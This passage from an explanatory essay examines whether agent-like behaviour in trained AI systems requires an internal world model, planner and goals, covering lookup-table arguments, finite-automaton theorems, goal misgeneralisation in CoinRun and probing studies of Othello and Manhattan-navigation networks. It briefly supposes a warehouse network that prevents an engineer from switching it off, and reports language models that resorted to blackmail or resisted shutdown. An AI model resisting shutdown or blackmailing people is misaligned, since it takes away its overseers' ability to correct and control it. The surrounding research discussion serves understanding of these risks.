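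Changing the odds can reveal some differences between the survivors. If the chance of winning rose to 90%, a trader who valued log wealth would stake 80% of her wealth, while one who followed a fixed rule would still stake 20%. Selection under many different odds would remove traders who follow the fixed rule and favour those who stake 2*p* − 1 of their wealth when the chance of winning is *p*. But a trader who values log wealth and one who uses this formula because her firm requires it would still place identical bets.

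## Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like internal structure

The two traders would bet differently if the payout changed. If a win paid three times the stake and the chance of winning were 60%, the trader who values log wealth would stake about 47%. The one who follows her firm's formula would still stake 20%, because the formula ignores the payout. Someone who had watched only even-money bets could not have predicted this without knowing how each trader chooses.

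The same problem arises with the warehouse network. Thousands of tests may show that it gets orders out on time, but not what it will do the first time an engineer tries to switch it off. It may treat the engineer as an obstacle if it chooses actions by predicting their effect on deliveries, but it will probably do something irrelevant if it retrieves stored responses.

*Agent-Structure Problem*, a page on the forum LessWrong, defines the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, raised it in 2019 and said he didn't know what "agent-like" should mean for behaviour or for architecture. In 2022, Wentworth asked a more specific question. If a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, does it almost certainly contain a world model and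 a search process, which takes in a problem and returns a plan? Wentworth wants these to be distinct parts that interact with the rest of the system through a narrow channel. By this standard, the good regulator theorem and the coherence theorems don't help answer the question, because they show only that a system behaves *as if* it had such parts.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The usual example of intelligent behaviour without the matching structure is a giant lookup table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. A team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the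 machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

The machine Block imagines responds sensibly to anything a judge types, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer worked out every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Garrabrant didn't regard a lookup table that behaves like an agent as a straightforward counterexample, because it may take an agent to produce one. He therefore allowed the agent-like structure to be somewhere in the system's causal history. This makes the claim more plausible but less useful for predicting what a trained network will do, because every trained network has engineers and an optimisation process in its history, whatever its internal structure.

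Block's table is also far too big to build. He considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but he needed only a logically possible machine, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long such a machine could keep going under the laws of physics. He calculated from the amount of information that space-time can store and transmit that the machine could last no more than a few seconds, as he explains in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

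### Ruling out tables by their size

Lookup tables are enormous even for modest tasks. If a policy receives one of 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the table needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry, the table takes up 100 million terabytes, whereas a neural network with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two.

Compression doesn't solve this problem. Harwood points out in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that even with the most efficient code, a table grows with its number of entries. Suppose there are only two actions, and 99% of the 10²⁰ entries list the same one, with no pattern to the exceptions. Each entry then takes an average of about 0.08 bits, so the whole table takes up about a million terabytes. A program that computes the answers can be much shorter. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would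 also have about 10²⁰ entries, but a few lines of code can compute them all with the method children learn at school.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, hopes to prove that a policy will nearly always have the structure of an agent if it does well in many environments and is far too short to be a lookup table. The reasoning is that something in such a policy must make up for the missing table entries. Altair's working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model that changes with new observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those outcomes.

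The proposed theorem has the following form.

1. A policy and an environment take turns. The environment produces an observation, the policy updates its internal state and acts, and the action changes the environment.
2. Every policy in some class runs in every environment in another class for *T* steps, and receives one score for its overall performance.
3. A filter discards policies that score more than ε below the ideal, and policies whose description is longer than ℓ.
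4. Each remaining policy π has a degree of agent structure *A*(π), which is about 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent.

Altair wants a function *f* such that *A*(π) ≥ *f*(*T*, ε, ℓ) for every remaining policy. Ideally, *f* would approach 1 as *T* grows, ε shrinks to zero and ℓ falls to the length of an ideal agent. If ℓ were any smaller, the filter would discard the ideal agent too. One could then use a neural network's size, running time and performance to work out how agent-like it must be.

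Altair doesn't call this a conjecture yet, because most of its terms are undefined. The class of environments, for example, must be varied enough that simple tricks fail. In a maze without loops, a robot that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the exit, so a very short policy can perform perfectly without being an agent. Altair also allows that some policies might approach perfect performance with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting.

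*A*(π) is the hardest term to define. A program could start with an arbitrary plan, make a random guess about the world that fits its evidence, adjust the plan slightly to suit that guess, then discard the guess and repeat many times. It may arrive at the same plan as an agent with a separate model and planner, but its memory would contain no overall model of the world. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the motion of every particle in that person's body. Its program would be enormous, but unlike a lookup table it wouldn't have to grow with the length of the conversation. Block doubts that this computer is intelligent. Whether it contains a planner depends on whether a simulated planner counts.

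### A theorem about finite automata

Altair suggests robustness as an alternative filter. A table that does well in one set of environments should do badly in a larger set, because it won't have the necessary entries. Winter Cross proves a theorem along these lines in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*.

The theorem concerns a growing series of finite environments. Each one contains all the states and goals of the one before, and no action leads from the old states to the new ones. A task consists of a starting state and a goal. A policy's performance in the *n*th environment, *P*ₙ, is the sum of its chances of success on all the tasks there, and its robustness is how fast *P*ₙ grows with *n*. Cross uses growth because in any single finite environment some table will come as close as we like to the best possible performance, so performance there can never rule out a table.

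A simple example is a corridor with *n* junctions, numbered from the exit. A robot must turn left at odd-numbered junctions and right at even-numbered ones, and every wrong turn leads to a dead end. The robot's goal is always to reach the exit, but it can start at any junction, so there are *n* tasks. Larger environments add junctions at the far end.

**Tables run out.** A table policy lists actions for a finite number of inputs and takes a default action *d* for all others. Each input includes the starting state and the goal, so the table covers only some finite number of tasks, *m*. On every other task, the policy takes action *d* at every step. Its performance is therefore at most

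*m* + *P*ₙ(always *d*)

In the corridor, a robot that always turns left succeeds only from junction 1, and one that always turns right never succeeds. A table that covers the first 1,000 junctions therefore succeeds on at most 1,000 tasks, however long the corridor is.

Suppose a policy is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action, in that its performance grows faster. By the bound, it can't be a table. Any policy that gives the same action for all but a finite number of inputs is a table, so this one must give at least two actions, *a* and *b*, for infinitely many inputs each.

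**The automaton must have loops.** Cross assumes that every policy is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, updates its state after each one, and takes the action attached to the state it ends in. Since infinitely many inputs lead to *a*, some have more symbols than the machine has states. While reading one of these, the machine must enter some state twice, so it goes round a loop. The same reasoning applies to *b*.

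Cross concludes that every policy above the bound has at least two "classifying" cycles, one for each action. A single loop can serve as both if it passes through states with different actions.

In the corridor, an automaton with two states is enough to succeed on all *n* tasks. If the input ends with the number of the current junction in binary, the robot can turn left when the last digit is 1 and right when it is 0. One state means that the last digit was 1 and the other that it was 0, and each has a loop because reading the same digit again leaves the automaton in the same state.

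The loops let the machine treat infinitely many inputs alike because of a feature they share, which no table can do. Cross admits that this falls far short of an agent. The corridor robot has everything the theorem guarantees but has no representation of the exit, cannot predict where a turn leads and never compares alternatives.

The theorem is also uninformative about many realistic tasks, because it compares growth rates and ignores constant factors. If a policy of always turning left solved one task in a thousand in every environment, its performance would grow as fast as that of a perfect policy, and no policy could exceed the bound. A network that accepts inputs only up to a fixed length also counts as a table by Cross's definition, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. Cross reports a similar result for automata with a stack for memory, but leaves more powerful machines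 for future work.

### Between the table and the planner

Many designs are neither tables nor planners, so ruling out tables would not show that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure. Block, for example, suggested a hybrid that would need far less memory than his original machine. It combined a small store of conversations with tricks from a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to words such as "father". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) comes close to assuming that every policy is either a table or an agent when it argues that tables are practical only in relatively simple environments, and that rich ones therefore require world-modelling.

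Some robots run on layers of if-then rules. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes a design with layers for avoiding obstacles, wandering and seeking a goal, in which the more basic rules can override the others. These robots are fast and cope well with changing surroundings, but struggle with long-term strategy.

Such rules can do much more with a little memory. Suppose two unlabelled buttons control the water level in a tank, one raising it and the other lowering it. A program can press one button, record whether the level rose, and from then on press whichever button moves the level towards 50. It will reach 50 from any starting level, whichever way round the buttons are. This program stores a target and one bit of information about the effects of its actions, but it doesn't search through possible futures.

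A system can also store plans in advance. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 places, and a routing table lists which way to go from each place towards each destination, which makes a million entries. A robot with this table always takes the shortest route, and if somebody moves it to the wrong aisle, it continues from there. Compiling the table required a search, but the robot doesn't search while following it. If a fallen shelf blocks an aisle, the robot keeps driving into the shelf until somebody compiles a new table, whereas a robot with a map and a planner could find a detour.

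Trained networks may also combine many rules of thumb. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) reports that language models do basic arithmetic with a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and promotes answers that fit it. For example, if one neuron promoted answers from 150 to 180 and another promoted answers ending in 4, both would promote only 154, 164 and 174. The models therefore use neither a table of sums nor the method that children learn. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that everything such networks do is a combination of simple, local functions like these. A commenter on the same essay replies that this is literally false of models that write out their reasoning, because they do more than combine heuristics.

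### Language models as tables of circuits

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that sceptics often portray language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. A post from March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, makes this comparison more carefully. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as the language models of early 2026 would be almost uncontrollable optimisers. Because these models did not appear to be, the post suggests that they were capable without an agent's internal structure.

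On this view, a language model is a huge collection of *circuits*, small computations that each contribute to the next token. The circuits are shallow because the network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token. They also overlap, so the network can hold far more circuits than it has neurons. One circuit's output can serve as another's input. Some other shallow process selects the circuits that suit the problem, much like looking up an entry in a table. Most of the search for good actions would then have happened during training.

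The post supports this partly by estimating how many sequential steps GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, needs for its computations. A large matrix multiplication takes only 13 or 14. The rest of the evidence is behavioural. Models seemed to try one strategy after another, and seldom used the details of a failure to design a better attempt. Even when they resorted to blackmail or resisted shutdown, they seemed to act opportunistically, without carefully hiding their actions or following a larger plan. These are one person's impressions of models up to early 2026, so they are weak evidence about later ones.

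The strongest objection in the comments is that a system can behave quite differently from its simple parts. Each gate in a computer processor does almost nothing, but a chess program running on the processor still searches through moves. The post's author acknowledges a version of this problem, since a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can perform many more steps in sequence, which might make the whole theory moot. The author suspects that such reasoning is still badly constrained because each token passes on only about ten bits. Commenters answer that later steps can also use the internal states from earlier positions, which hold much more information, and that people reason well despite limited short-term memory.

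The post also draws an optimistic conclusion about safety, based on a guess that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits and that thorough training could check nearly all of them and remove the bad ones. One commenter asks what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers to be aligned. Another thinks many shallow circuits could together encode a world model, and expects this kind of alignment to hold only in situations similar to the training data.

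*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) derives a more testable prediction from a similar idea. It proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity in the training data should then predict failure better for models than for people, for instance in chess with slightly changed rules. But this prediction depends on what counts as similar. Two sums with no digits in common are very similar to anyone who knows how to add. A model resembles a lookup table less as the similarities it can use become more abstract.

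### What a limit on size favours

A policy too small to store a separate response for every situation has to use the same computation in many of them, and it can do well only if that computation responds to something those situations have in common. The storage limit in Wentworth's memory theorem similarly makes a system merge signals that have the same implications. Whether the shared computation amounts to a planner depends on the tasks.

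In the warehouse with 1,000 places, for example, naming one of four exits takes 2 bits, so a routing table for a single destination needs 2,000 bits. A map has to record where each of the 4,000 exits leads, at about 10 bits each, so it needs about 40,000 bits plus a short search program. A robot that only goes to the packing station can therefore have a much shorter program without a map. With more than about 20 destinations, the map is shorter, and with all 1,000, the routing table is about 50 times as long as the map.

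These figures assume an irregular layout. If the warehouse were a plain grid, the rule "go along the row, then up the column" would be shorter than either the map or the table. Planning also takes time, which a limit on description length does not restrict. A company that needed every decision within a millisecond might prefer the routing table despite its size.

A limit on size doesn't favour storing a goal inside the robot either. If the destination changes with every order, the robot has to receive it from outside, and a permanently stored destination would waste space. If the destination is always the packing station, the 2,000-bit table is enough. Following its entries takes the robot there, but no entry specifies the packing station, so an engineer who wanted to change the robot's goal would have no single entry to edit.

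## From the best possible policy to the policy that selection produces

Most of the theorems concern policies that are optimal or close to it. Step 1 of the argument from good performance to goals, the claim that selection yields high performance, is meant to supply such policies. But training the warehouse network starts from a random network and makes many small changes that raise its score on the orders it receives, without ranking every possible policy. Training may stop before the policy is close to optimal, and the orders may leave out situations that a theorem depends on. Even a policy that does well in every situation might rely on an inaccurate picture of the world if that picture is more useful than an accurate one.

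### Where a search can stop

Suppose the warehouse network would ship more orders on time if it kept track of jams. Let *a* be how accurately it records them and *b* how strongly its routing depends on the record, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is

0.80 + 0.15*ab* − 0.02(*a* + *b*)

The last term subtracts a little from the score for each mechanism, as a penalty on large parameters would. With both mechanisms fully developed, the network scores 0.91. With neither, it scores 0.80, and any small change lowers the score, because a record doesn't help if nothing uses it, and neither does relying on an empty one. Improving the record raises the score only if *b* is already above about 0.13, and likewise relying on it more helps only if *a* is above that level.

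*Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that most improves the score. If *a* and *b* both start at 0.1, gradient descent returns them to zero. If they both start at 0.2, it raises them to 1. Mutation faces the same barrier unless a single mutation develops both mechanisms at once. The barrier is probably less of a problem in a large network, because the network has many randomly set parts and some of them may start on the right side of a barrier like this.

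In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a result of this kind about the evolution of perception. If we ignore chance events, a population settles on the best perceptual system that mutation can reach from where it started, which need not be the best one overall. In one of his simulations, a population that started in the wrong region stayed there with a worse system.

Wentworth therefore expects selection to find *broad* optima, policies that still do well after a small change to their parameters. If everything near an excellent policy scores badly, no series of small improvements leads to it. Breadth also tends to favour simple policies. For example, if one policy needs 10 particular on-off parameters to have the right values and a better policy needs 20, random settings produce the simpler one 1,024 times as often.

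Selection can also miss an improvement that rarely matters. Suppose the network mishandles a kind of order that makes up one in 10,000. If a company compares the network with a corrected version on the same 10,000 orders, the two have a 37% chance of tying because no order of that kind comes up. The uncorrected network's average regret is tiny, but its regret on goals that involve those orders may be close to 1, which would make Richens and colleagues' error bound useless.

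Dalla Riva's simulations show that creatures can perform well without perceiving their world accurately. He gave simulated creatures enough percepts to tell all 11 states of their world apart. About 65% of the population ended up with fully accurate perception when the tasks clearly distinguished every pair of states, but hardly any did when telling some pairs apart made almost no difference to any task. Yet the inaccurate populations made smaller errors on average, because the states they confused rarely required different responses.

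### Two policies with the same training score

Suppose that throughout training every urgent parcel has a red label and no other parcel does. One policy ships urgent parcels first, and another ships parcels with red labels first. The two make the same choice every time, so they get the same score, and further training on these parcels cannot favour either. If a new supplier then puts red labels on parcels that can wait and blue labels on urgent ones, the two policies will ship them in opposite orders.

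Likewise, if no engineer tries to switch the network off during training, a policy that would allow a shutdown and one that would prevent it can get the same score.

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a large variety of computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

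Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new situation, and that its actions be better predicted by assuming it optimises some reward than by assuming it doesn't. The goal is therefore defined by the agent's behaviour. The researchers say they do not show that the agent has learned an optimisation process of its own.

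These agents' goal is also hard to identify. "Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit the training levels, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the *critic*, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to go right. The coin may also have had some influence, since the agents missed it slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

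In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a line, so nothing in the reward made choosing the gem a mistake. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

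More varied training can fix the problem if it varies the right thing. Training on thousands of layouts taught the agents to handle new layouts, but not to look for the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. An agent that ran past all of those coins would have lost only 0.2 of its 10 points per level on average, so a small difference in score can be enough to change the agents' behavior if training keeps acting on it.

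Later researchers repeated the result and found further remedies. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still misgeneralised after 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. It also reports that another kind of agent learned the right goal by continuing to train on the test levels without reward information. This agent, however, had access to levels where the coin and the wall were in different places.

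### Whether selection favours accurate perception

Some researchers argue that selection works against accurate models of the world. The best-known argument is the "fitness beats truth" theorem of the mathematician Chetan Prakash, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and others. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* describes a hypothetical creature that receives a signal from each of several things it could choose. A creature with the *Truth* strategy works out the most probable meaning of each signal, and chooses the signal for which that meaning has the highest fitness value. A creature with the *Fitness-only* strategy averages the fitness values of all of each signal's possible meanings, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

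In their example there are three foods and two signals.

| Food | Fitness value | Probability after signal 1 | Probability after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

The Truth creature takes signal 1 to mean B and signal 2 to mean C, so it chooses signal 1 and gets an average fitness of 5. The Fitness-only creature chooses signal 2 and gets 6.6, mostly because signal 2 is more likely than signal 1 to mean the excellent food A.

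Fitness-only can never get a lower average fitness than Truth from a free choice, because it is defined as choosing the highest average. With *n* possible signals, Prakash and colleagues calculate that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) over all possible fitness values and prior probabilities. For 11 signals this is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The calculation assumes that every pairing of the two strategies' favourite signals is equally likely, which is doubtful because both strategies use the same fitness values. For example, if each signal had only one possible meaning, the two strategies would always agree, however many signals there were.

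The theorem is also weaker evidence against world models than its name suggests. The Fitness-only creature uses the whole posterior, while the Truth creature keeps only the most probable state. Anyone betting on the food would do what the Fitness-only creature does. So the theorem mainly shows that reducing a posterior to a single guess before acting is a mistake.

Admittedly, a creature could behave the same way without a posterior. It could store the numbers 5 and 6.6, or just prefer signal 2. Either works as long as the fitness values stay the same. If food A became poisonous, the creature would have to learn a new preference or work one out from the probabilities. Prakash and colleagues say their theorem also covers changing fitness values, since Fitness-only does at least as well at every moment. But this assumes the creature recalculates its averages after each change, which requires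 information about the world as well as about fitness.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of having several goals with a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools. Suppose pools have four levels of salt and the eggs survive only at levels 2 and 3. The frog then needs to perceive only whether a pool is good or bad for eggs, so fresh water and very salty water can look the same to it. But suppose the frog also eats larvae that live at levels 1 and 2. Level 1 is now good for food only, level 2 for both, level 3 for eggs only and level 4 for neither. A frog that perceives only whether a pool is good for eggs and whether it is good for food can therefore tell which of the four levels of salt the pool has.

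Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Their creatures chose among 11 quantities of a resource but saw each quantity only as red or green. Each creature inherited which quantities looked red, with occasional mutations, and creatures that collected higher payoffs had more offspring. The researchers counted perception as accurate if every quantity of one colour was smaller than every quantity of the other. A *task* was a rule that assigned a payoff to each quantity, and the creatures always knew which task they faced.

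| Number of tasks | Runs in which accurate perception became most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

How much the tasks differed mattered more than how many there were. The randomly chosen tasks were often similar, but with just two very different tasks, accurate perception won in every run.

These simulations assume that perception stays the same when the goal changes. Without that assumption, a creature could use a different inaccurate picture of the world for each goal. Berke and colleagues think human perception is mostly fixed, though this is controversial. Whether the assumption holds for trained networks is even less clear, because a network that receives its goal as an input can process its other inputs differently for each goal. The simulations also set a low standard for accuracy. Most of the winning creatures could see only whether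 a quantity was in the lower or the upper half of the range.

Dalla Riva derives both results from one condition. If perception is fixed and has enough capacity, the best perceptual system must distinguish two states of the world if tasks that give them different values come up with positive probability, and it can merge all other pairs without loss. With a single task, perception only has to distinguish states that differ in payoff. Adding tasks can increase the number of states it must distinguish but never reduce it. Wentworth's memory theorem has nearly the same condition, since it requires that different posteriors call for different actions in at least one task. "Fitness beats truth" therefore describes what happens when tasks are not varied enough to meet the conditions of the world-model theorems, so it is not a counterexample to them.

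### Evolution, markets and machine learning

How well selection meets the theorems' conditions depends on the process.

| | Strength of selection | Variety of tasks | Cost of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Weak in each generation, but acts over very many | Whatever a lineage encounters, including rivals and predators | Energy, time to develop, harmful mutations |
| Market competition | Strong for frequent, measurable bets, otherwise often weak | Changing prices, technologies and competitors | Salaries, delay, coordination |
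| Machine-learning training | Strong, since each step can adjust every parameter | Whatever the developers include | Largely fixed when developers choose the network's size |

Chance severely limits evolution. In standard models, a new mutation that gives its carrier 1% more offspring still dies out about 98% of the time. Gradient descent uses far more of the available evidence, because each step uses information about how every parameter affects the score.

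The market example is strongest where trading resembles a long series of bets. Wentworth notes in the comments on his post that you can work out probabilities for a stock's future price from the prices of its options. The commenter Edouard Harris explains that this works because traders earn more if they price options correctly, and those with the most money have usually survived several rounds of selection. Even there, as the Kelly example showed, the favoured strategy depends on how the market rewards success. Most business decisions are made much less often than option trades and are harder to score.

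Harris adds that competition creates its own variety, because after a few rounds of selection much of an environment's complexity comes from the other competitors. He describes training a neural network as selection without competition, although developers can add competition by training agents against one another. *Understanding Selection Theorems* also counts it as selection when a researcher scraps some AI designs and keeps others. The researcher can reject a network for faults that its training did not measure.

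Varied environments may favour planning as well as accurate perception. Wentworth repeats an informal argument that a choice fixed during training has to suit every environment the system will meet, while a later choice can use what the system has observed about its current environment. If the best choice varies a lot and the system can observe what it depends on, it makes sense to leave some of the search for that choice to the system. He thinks turning this argument into a theorem is a promising project.

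Wentworth gives the example that sessile organisms, which stay in one place, rarely evolve brains. The extra resources that complexity requires help explain this. An oak faces varied weather, pests and neighbours, but it can't move to a better spot or escape a beetle, so a brain would use energy every day and have few quick decisions to improve. The Transmitter's *The fox, the shrew, and you* describes the brain as a device for foraging, and discusses the sea squirt, which swims when young and supposedly consumes its own brain after it settles in one place. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) argue similarly that perception saves a creature time and energy by hiding most of the world's complexity.

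We should be careful about applying this to trained networks. A developer pays for every parameter whether or not the network uses it to model anything, so a small improvement in the score may be enough for a world model to develop. But different uses compete for the same parameters, and companies that want cheap, fast systems often choose smaller networks.

### When it is safe to assume high performance

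It is safest to measure performance rather than infer it from selection. If the warehouse network ships 95% of a certain kind of order on time in fresh tests, then however training found its policy, its regret on such orders is at most about 0.05, because no policy can ship more than 100% of them on time.

This is less helpful for goals that even the best policy often fails to achieve, which include many of the goals in the recovery theorems. When an investigator asks about 100 robots in a crowded aisle, the best achievable chance of success near the switching point is only slightly above one half. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time might then have almost no regret, but she can't tell without knowing the best achievable rate.

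Without direct tests, we have to rely on what we know about the selection process. The better policies must be reachable through a series of small changes, each of which improves the score by enough to outweigh noise and the penalty for added complexity. The process must also include the tasks that the theorem assumes, or tasks that require the same knowledge, often enough for failures to affect which policy is selected. To predict behaviour in a new situation, we also need training to have separated any features that occur separately there. These conditions are plausible for how a network ships ordinary orders after long training on varied ones, but not for how it responds to being switched off if training never included anything similar.

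## World models, planning and goals found in trained networks

Researchers can train a network and examine what it contains, rather than infer this from selection. They have looked for models of the environment, planning and goals, which correspond to steps 2 to 4 of the argument from good performance to goals. Most of the networks are small and deal with artificial worlds, such as board games and simulated cities, where researchers know the true state and can compare it with what they find in the network.

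### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. The network received only the names of squares, such as C5 or E3, with no information about the rules or the board, and learned to predict the next one. After training, 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93% before. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a network trained without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

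They trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with over 25% on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes work if they are trained to distinguish "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the network represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. A probe can therefore fail even when the network represents the information, if the probe is trained to find it in a different form.

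A successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the board, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as black instead of white, let the network finish its computation, and checked whether its predictions now suited the altered board. They found that they could control the network's output this way. An intervention like this shows that the output depends on the representation, but it needs a control because a large random change to the activations may also alter the output.

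Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) repeated the search for a board representation in seven language models. They matched internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across models. Nayebi's corollary about convergence would lead us to expect this similarity, but it assumes minimal memory, and these models all learned from the same kind of data.

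Another interpretation is that the networks represent only as much of the board as they need to list the legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. The original training had rewarded only legal moves, so it did little to make the networks distinguish boards with the same legal moves, except where the difference would matter later in the game.

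### Beliefs about a hidden process

Wentworth's memory theorem predicts that a system stores a posterior. Shai and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. They trained a transformer to predict symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of the symbols would assign a probability to each state, and we can plot the three probabilities as a point in a triangle. The point moves as more symbols arrive, and the places it visits form a fractal. The researchers found a linear projection of the network's activations that closely reproduced this fractal.

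With three states and three symbols, however, the posterior can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities, which any good predictor has to produce. The researchers therefore also used a process in which different posteriors can give the same next-symbol probabilities, and the network's activations still reflected the differences between those posteriors. This is good evidence that the network stores information about the hidden state, but weaker evidence that it stores nothing else, which is the part of Wentworth's theorem that depends on minimal memory.

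### Good routes and bad maps

Predicting legal moves can be a very easy test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move over 99% of the time.

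Their main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers to produce directions such as "north" or "south-west", given a starting point and a destination. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

The researchers then tested whether the networks recognised when two routes had led to the same place. If two taxis are at the same intersection with the same destination, any continuation that is possible for one is possible for the other. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers also tested detours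 by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. Only 8% of the shortest-route network's routes remained valid when they replaced 10% of its turns, while 97% of the random-walk network's routes remained valid even when they replaced half.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the random-walk network and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used the activation pattern for a random intersection. The network also represented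 streets. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection usually grew the most.

The network failed mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, so noise can make the pattern for a wrong intersection the strongest. This happens most when the taxi has already made many turns but is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for recognising that two routes lead to the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all the pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that had failed this recognition test, the activations encoded the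 correct shared intersection at the point where the routes met.

This network stores a good map that is only partly evident in its behaviour, whereas Richens and colleagues' recovery theorem shows that an investigator can compute a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't store one. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers only competent agents. But the correction raised success on difficult detours only from 63% to 72%, and someone who cares about reliability could reasonably say that the map isn't much use if the network often misapplies it.

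The shortest-route network is harder to reconcile with the view that good performance requires a world model, because it was excellent at its task. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from it to the same standard, and could recover 23.5% of the streets, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk network. It did have what they call a goal compass, a representation of the destination's direction that steers the taxi. The shortest-route network was smaller, but size does not explain the difference, since they could read only 17.1% of intersections from a network as large as the random-walk one that was trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes.

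Random walks visit places from many directions and include wrong turns, so predicting them requires more knowledge of the streets. This fits the theorems' requirement for varied tasks, although the random-walk network also had about three times as many training rides as the network of the same size. The random-walk network first grouped intersections that allow the same moves and only later learned to tell the members of each group apart, which resembles Dalla Riva's account of perception.

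### Predicting orbits without Newton

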